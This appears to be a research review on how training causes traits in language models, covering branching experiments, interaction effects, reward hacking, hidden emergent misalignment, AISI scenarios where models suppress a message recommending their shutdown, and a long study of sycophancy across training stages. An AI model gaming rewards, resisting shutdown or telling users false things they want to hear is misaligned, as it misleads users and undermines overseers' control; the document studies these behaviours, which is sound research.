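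These results can mislead because the step size usually shrinks towards the end of a run, so a late change has little time and only small steps in which to take effect. Researchers also have to restore the optimiser's running averages along with the weights. A branch with nothing changed is a useful control, since it should end about where the original run did.

Researchers need to measure the trait separately at each checkpoint. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which a smooth curve of average loss hid sudden improvements in particular skills. They also describe induction heads, attention heads that formed early in training as models got better at learning from examples in the prompt. Models rely less on these heads for a particular task as they memorise it, so a study of the finished model alone could underestimate how much the heads had contributed to the ability.

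Two things that appear together needn't be cause and effect. In The Gradient, Saphra draws a comparison with antibiotic resistance, which biologists study by exposing bacteria to antibiotics instead of waiting to see what happens. Trott and a colleague likewise intervened in models to study how they handle words with several meanings. At around step 1,000, their models began to distinguish the "lamb" in "marinated lamb" from the one in "friendly lamb". In a small model, certain attention heads began to attend to the adjective that clarifies the meaning at about the same time. The researchers then disabled these heads at every checkpoint. This did more harm than disabling random heads, but only once the ability had appeared, as expected if the heads contributed to it. Larger models lost less, because other heads could perform the same function.

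### When shares of blame are undefined

Even a complete set of experiments may not show how much each cause contributes to a trait. Suppose researchers train a model four ways, with and without confounded data and with and without a biased reward, and find the following rates of the trait.

| | Neutral reward | Biased reward |
|---|---|---|
| Data that separate the features | 2% | 5% |
| Confounded data | 4% | 30% |

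Together the two causes raise the rate by 28 points. Confounded data alone add 2 points and the biased reward alone adds 3, so the other 23 points, or 82% of the rise, appear only when both are present. If we start from the finished model instead, fixing only the reward removes 26 of the 28 points and fixing only the data removes 25, so each cause seems responsible for about nine-tenths of the rise.

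Averaging the results from the two orders of adding the causes would give 14.5 points to the reward and 13.5 to the data. These add up to 28 only because the method splits the 23 shared points equally, and no experiment supports an equal split over any other.

The size of the interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. The biased reward multiplies the odds of the trait by about 2.6 when the data separate the features. If it did the same with confounded data, the rate would rise from 4% to 9.7%. The rate instead reaches 30%, which makes the odds about four times what the separate effects would produce. On a log-odds scale, the interaction accounts for 45% of the rise instead of 82%.

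Richard Lewontin, who co-wrote the paper on spandrels, made the underlying argument about genes and environment in "The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" (1974). If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can count how many each laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't sensibly say how much of the wall each built. An analysis of variance doesn't solve this, because its result depends on which combinations are in the sample. In a laboratory that always uses confounded data, the only variation is between 4% and 30%, and the reward seems to explain all of it. In a laboratory that always uses the biased reward, the data seem to explain all the variation.

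Jose and Stastny deliberately produced an interaction like this. They trained a model on about 19,000 invented documents saying that reward hackers prefer consequentialist answers to ethical questions, meaning answers that judge an action by its results. Neither the documents nor learning to hack had much effect alone, but a model trained on the documents before it learned to hack gave consequentialist reasons much more often. Researchers can still say what would happen if they removed either cause, which is what a developer needs to know when choosing a remedy.

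### Errors in tracing a cause

A successful fix is weak evidence about what caused a trait. In a comment on *Inoculation prompting*, a member of one inoculation project explains the original theory that a model never learns to disregard instructions if they ask for the behaviour that training reinforces. The commenter now thinks the method works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training doesn't strengthen a "reward hacking persona". The fix is the same under both theories, so its success doesn't favour either.

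A fix may also hide a trait without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. When the model was told in the system prompt to put its answer in a Python string, as if it were writing code, the rate was 25.0%. With the same prompt and only 20% insecure code in the data, the rate was still 22.3%. Training first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations left similar hidden misbehaviour. Someone using only the standard questions would have concluded that the harmless data had removed the cause.

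A trait that first becomes visible during reinforcement learning may have existed before it. If one answer in 1,000 has the trait beforehand, a test of 200 answers will miss it 82% of the time. If the reward then multiplies the trait's odds by 100, it will appear in about 9% of answers and look new. *Countdown-Code* (2026) notes that large studies of reward hacking have left open whether hacking comes purely from reinforcement learning or is already latent after earlier training. Its experiments suggest that earlier training can seed severe hacking, even in otherwise weak models. To check whether a trait was already present, researchers can take many more samples from the starting checkpoint, or calculate the probability that checkpoint gives to examples of the trait.

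Experiments on a finished model can identify what triggers a behaviour without explaining where the behaviour came from. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) ran one of the largest such experiments at AISI, described in *Propensity Inference*. They placed 23 language models in 11 scenarios that offered a chance to do something people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommends shutting the AI down. They varied 12 features of each scenario independently and collected over 600,000 samples. Six features were strategic, meaning they affected what the AI stood to gain or lose, such as threats to replace it and conflicts between its goals and people's. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text.

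The two groups of features predicted behaviour about equally well. Because the researchers set each feature at random, this is good evidence about what influences these models in these scenarios. It doesn't show why the models are sensitive to a goal conflict. They could have learned this sensitivity from fiction, from fine-tuning examples or from a reward, and all three would produce the same result in the test.

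Järviniemi and colleagues also describe an error that can spoil the test. Suppose a researcher writes a scenario with a threat to the AI, sees no misbehaviour, and keeps adjusting the wording until some appears. Removing the threat then makes the model behave better, and the researcher concludes that the model was protecting itself. But almost any change might have had this effect, because the researcher had tuned the exact wording to produce misbehaviour. To avoid this error, the AISI team tested each adjustment on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

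### What outsiders can do

Most researchers can't retrain a commercial model, but some companies let customers fine-tune one. Tan and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for their experiments on GPT-4.1, as did Dubiński and colleagues. Such services let outsiders vary the data, instructions and sometimes random seeds while starting from the same model. These experiments show how the model responds to further training, but they give only indirect evidence of what its earlier training did.

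Outsiders need open models to study the earlier stages of training. With these, they can compare published checkpoints and seeds, search open training data, and edit answers to see which changes affect an open reward model's score. They can also recreate a suspected cause on a small scale. For example, the main experiment by Jose and Stastny used only 24 steps of reinforcement learning per run. But a small copy can lack whatever mattered in the original, which may be why the open models at AISI became misaligned less reliably than Anthropic's.

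Comparing successive versions of a commercial chatbot is easier, but outsiders learn less from it because companies usually change the data, the reward and the base model together. Varying the prompt is still worthwhile if researchers choose the variations in advance and use them to establish when the trait appears. To find out what caused the trait, researchers would need figures that only the developer has. Two of the most useful would be how often the trait appears just before reinforcement learning and how often it appears in several runs without the suspected reward.

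## Sycophancy traced through each stage of training

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it isn't true. Researchers usually attribute it to preference training, since people who compare answers may favour the ones that agree with them. Several developers of open models have published checkpoints from each stage of training, so researchers can test that explanation. The results depend on which kind of sycophancy they measure.

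### Three behaviours under one name

A sycophantic model may adopt an opinion because the user holds it, abandon a correct answer because the user objects, or praise the user too much. These behaviours can have separate causes. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that agreement and flattery correspond to independent directions in a model's internal activity.

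In the usual test for opinions, the user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. A model that ignored the description would agree with the user about half the time. To test for abandoned answers, researchers ask a factual question and then challenge the model's correct reply. ELEPHANT comes closest to testing for praise. It uses another model to judge whether advice emotionally validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

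If a model abandons correct answers less often after training, that doesn't prove it has become less responsive to pressure, because the rate also depends on how strongly the model preferred the true answer to begin with. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) measures this initial preference, $S_0 = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false})$, and how far pressure shifts it, $\Delta S$. The model switches to the false answer when $S_0 + \Delta S < 0$. Suppose training raises $S_0$ from 2 to 5 and changes $\Delta S$ from −3 to −4. The model stops switching, even though pressure now shifts its preference further. Across 23 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, switching fell from 23.3% to 16.3% on the same questions, mainly because the tuned models had a stronger initial preference for the truth.

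Each behaviour has three causes to find. The origin is whatever first produced it, amplification is whatever made it more common, and maintenance is whatever now keeps it from declining.

### Agreement before preference training

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that models with little or no preference training already repeated users' views back to them, and that larger models did this more. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues repeated the opinion test on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The base models agreed with the user 71% to 72% of the time, and the finished models 92% to 94%. Since 50% is neutral, about half of the finished models' agreement above that level was there before post-training.

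The rest of the sycophancy appeared at different stages in different models. In SmolLM3, most of it came from mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on a smaller, better-chosen set of texts. In Tülu 3, fine-tuning added 12.7 points and preference training added 7.2. In OLMo 3, the largest increase, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a final stage of reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. If those rewards did not depend on users' opinions, the increase was a byproduct, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

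They conclude that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy, partly because the fine-tuned checkpoints had already reached at least 85% of the final score on every test. For opinions, the scores include the agreement expected by chance. Subtracting 50 points for chance from the fine-tuned and final scores lowers OLMo 3's fine-tuned checkpoint to 68% of the final excess over chance, which is still most of it.

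These measurements show when the behaviour appears, but not why. One plausible explanation is that people who state a political view usually go on to support it, so agreement lowers the prediction loss. To test this, researchers could pretrain small models on text edited so that stated views no longer predict what follows, and see whether the models still agree with users.

Perez and colleagues' result about size does not extend to every measure. De Marez and colleagues found that larger instruction-tuned models abandoned the truth less often, while the rate in base models hardly changed with size. But in tests by Blank and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 abandoned correct answers 22.5 times as often as the 0.6-billion version. De Marez and colleagues applied pressure in the original question, while Blank and colleagues challenged an answer the model had already given.

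### Unstable answers in base models

Yang and colleagues also found that base models abandoned correct answers 59% to 78% of the time, more often than the finished versions did. Some of this may be instability, because a base model might change its answer no matter what the user said next.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, controlled for this at 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages. They showed each model a short moral account, such as one from someone who put peanuts in a friend's cookies because the friend had a severe nut allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict, so every checkpoint started from the same answer. The user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 changed its verdict with an average probability of 46% after the neutral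 remark alone.

Most lineages yielded to disagreement before post-training, even after subtracting this instability. In OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, the extra effect of a disagreeing user rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction data was added. In Apertus, another open model, the effect was 10 points in the base model and 27 after fine-tuning. Over all of post-training, the effect rose in some lineages and fell in others, with a median change of 11 points.

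The timing in OLMo 3 suggests that the instruction data caused the sycophancy, but other things changed at the same time. To be sure, researchers would have to repeat mid-training with ordinary text in place of the instruction data. The planted verdicts may also have affected the results. Huang and Cai cite a study in which base models rarely gave up their own correct answers when a user merely challenged them, while post-trained models did give them up.

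Huang and Cai also looked at which questions a model yields on, and found that post-training mattered much more for this. They used earlier checkpoints to predict which questions finished models would yield on, after accounting for how the models behaved without pressure. Pretraining checkpoints generally predicted little. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the checkpoint from the end of preference training removed 85% of the remaining error, while a different model trained from the same base removed only 19%. So a general tendency to yield can come from the base model, but post-training largely determines which questions the model yields on. A developer who tests only the average rate of yielding could miss a large change in which users get bad answers.

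### Reassurance learned in fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues' base models scored 41% to 53% on ELEPHANT, and their fine-tuned models scored 75% to 84%. No later stage changed a score by more than about four points. The score combines several behaviours, but emotional validation on its own also rose sharply with fine-tuning in all three models. These models are therefore unlikely to have learned to reassure users during preference training.

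The open models may have copied the habit of reassuring people from other models that learned it in preference training. Frontier models that had been through preference training wrote a sizable share of the fine-tuning data, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out this explanation. One way to test it would be to fine-tune separate copies of one base model on three sets of answers to the same prompts: one written by people, one by a model before preference training, and one by the same model afterwards.

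Validation is also an imperfect measure of sycophantic praise, since reassurance is sometimes the right response. A direct test would have models assess work of known quality and measure how far their praise exceeds what the work deserves.

### When raters' preferences raise sycophancy

The best-known evidence that preference training contributes to sycophancy comes from a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. In a dataset of human comparisons, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. According to Shapira and colleagues, this held after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Sharma and colleagues also found that optimising answers against a preference model could increase several forms of sycophancy.

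A preference for agreement in most comparisons does not guarantee that the reward will favour it. Shapira and colleagues consider pairs of one answer $y_1$ that agrees with a user's false belief and one answer $y_0$ that corrects it. If $P$ is the probability that raters prefer $y_1$, the relevant quantity for the usual kind of reward model is the average log-odds:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P}{1-P}\right]$$

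When the reward model can fit the raters' preferences exactly, agreeing answers get a higher average reward precisely when $B$ is positive. In that case, weak optimisation makes agreement more common. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer with probability 0.6 in nine pairs out of ten, but with probability 0.01 in the tenth, where agreeing would be outrageous. They prefer agreement 54% of the time overall, yet $B$ is about −0.09, so correcting answers get a slightly higher average reward.

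Shapira and colleagues tested reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers received a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. The researchers then used best-of-$N$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ answers, on a fine-tuned model. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing answers had received the higher average reward and fell on the others.

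This is good evidence that reward can amplify sycophancy, because choosing among finished answers involves no update rule. But it does not show how much of a chatbot's sycophancy came from reward. A model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than its fine-tuned starting point, even though corrections received higher reward on most questions. Large effects on a minority of questions or a bias in the training algorithm could explain this.

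A stronger test would plant a preference for agreement in the comparisons at several known rates. If raters preferred the agreeing answer in a share $q$ of all such pairs, and nothing else affected the reward, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight $b$ would multiply the odds of agreement by

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/b}$$

With $b = 0.5$, a model that starts at 10% agreement should end at about 5% if $q$ is 40%, 20% if $q$ is 60%, and 64% if $q$ is 80%. Differences from these predictions would measure what the rest of training adds.

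Researchers could also remove the reward's effect directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement with false beliefs that stops optimisation from increasing it, which is

$$b \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{R/b}$ among agreeing and correcting answers. No penalty applies if $m_1$ is the smaller. Comparing training runs with and without this penalty would show how much of the increase the reward had caused. They have not yet run that comparison, and it would need a reliable way to detect agreement, since a model could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

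### Amplification without examples of sycophancy

Preference data can increase sycophancy even when the preferred answers are no more agreeable than the rejected ones. Blank and colleagues asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model answered correctly, then objected with lines such as "Are you sure?". OLMo 3 abandoned 12% of its correct answers after fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. Yet among about 260,000 preference pairs, they found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and none showed a model wrongly giving in. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

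The main source of the increase was a set of 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B had written every preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, making the small model's answers the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. Both runs used the same prompts and answers, so the difference was caused by which model's answers were preferred.

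The larger model was also more sycophantic. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the log ratio of their sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the student's rate. In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* whatever distinguished the larger model's writing and selection *of* its sycophancy. A student can acquire a liking for owls from number sequences in much the same way. The trait is therefore a byproduct of the preference data, even though the preference labels caused it to spread.

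Teacher size could explain part of the correlation, because larger teachers tend to be both more capable and more sycophantic. The 0.6% could also be partly due to the model learning to ignore objections, which would improve its score on this test without making it better at judging them. To separate these explanations, researchers could use two teachers of equal size and ability and make one of them sycophantic beforehand.

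Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs that seemed most closely linked to the change, with little effect. Changing the teacher models worked better. The other half of OLMo 3's preference data came from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 choosing the better answers, and training on that half alone produced less than half of the increase. Tülu 3's original data also came from a mixed pool, and its sycophancy rate fell slightly during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to more than double its fine-tuned level, so changing the data alone can raise or lower sycophancy.

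Yang and colleagues measured the same stage of OLMo 3 and found a much smaller increase, from 60.5% to 63.8%. Their higher starting point doesn't explain the gap, since the odds of abandoning an answer grew about 3.5-fold in Blank and colleagues' test but only 1.15-fold in Yang and colleagues'. Yang and colleagues used open-ended maths and medical questions and increasingly elaborate objections. Testing both kinds of objection on both sets of questions could show which difference matters.

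The number of training examples is a poor guide to how much each stage contributes to sycophancy. Yang and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning matters more than preference training because it uses 7 to 43 times as many examples, with a similar average level of sycophancy by their internal measure. But preference training learns from the difference between two answers, and they found that the preferred answers scored higher on that measure than the rejected ones in all three model families.

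### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, and withdrew it within days. The company later said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. It believed these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

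Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy increases more when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answer, since someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. Independent raters would not necessarily hold the same belief. Thumbs-up ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt, so they might be especially risky.

The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI inferred it from what had changed. Withdrawing the update undid all the changes at once, which establishes that the update was responsible but not which changes in it caused the sycophancy. As with the goblins, OpenAI has published no retraining runs that would identify the cause. Such runs would have to vary the ratings and the other changes separately, because the company suspected that the changes had caused the problem in combination.

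### Origin, amplification and maintenance

Researchers have the least evidence about what maintains sycophancy. In OLMo 3, the rate of abandoned answers stayed roughly level through the reinforcement learning that followed DPO, according to Blank and colleagues. The ELEPHANT scores also stayed high after fine-tuning. These behaviours may persist only because nothing removes them. Researchers could test this by branching the training runs.

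Except for the one for GPT-4o, the attributions below come from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and they may not hold for the largest commercial models. The effect of the two Qwen teachers is the best established, because the experiment changed only the preference labels.

| Behaviour | Origin | Amplification | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a stated view | Pretraining, possibly because agreement helps predict text | Mid-training, fine-tuning, preference training or later reinforcement learning, depending on the model | Unknown, though no later stage removes it |
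| Abandoning a correct answer | Often pretraining or mid-training, with instruction data a likely cause in OLMo 3 | In OLMo 3, the contrast between a more and a less sycophantic teacher; reward can also do it when it favours agreement | Persists after preference training, with no evidence that it needs further reward |
| Praise and reassurance | Fine-tuning data in the open models, perhaps copied from models that a reward had shaped | Probably user ratings combined with other changes in GPT-4o; little after fine-tuning in the open models | Unknown |
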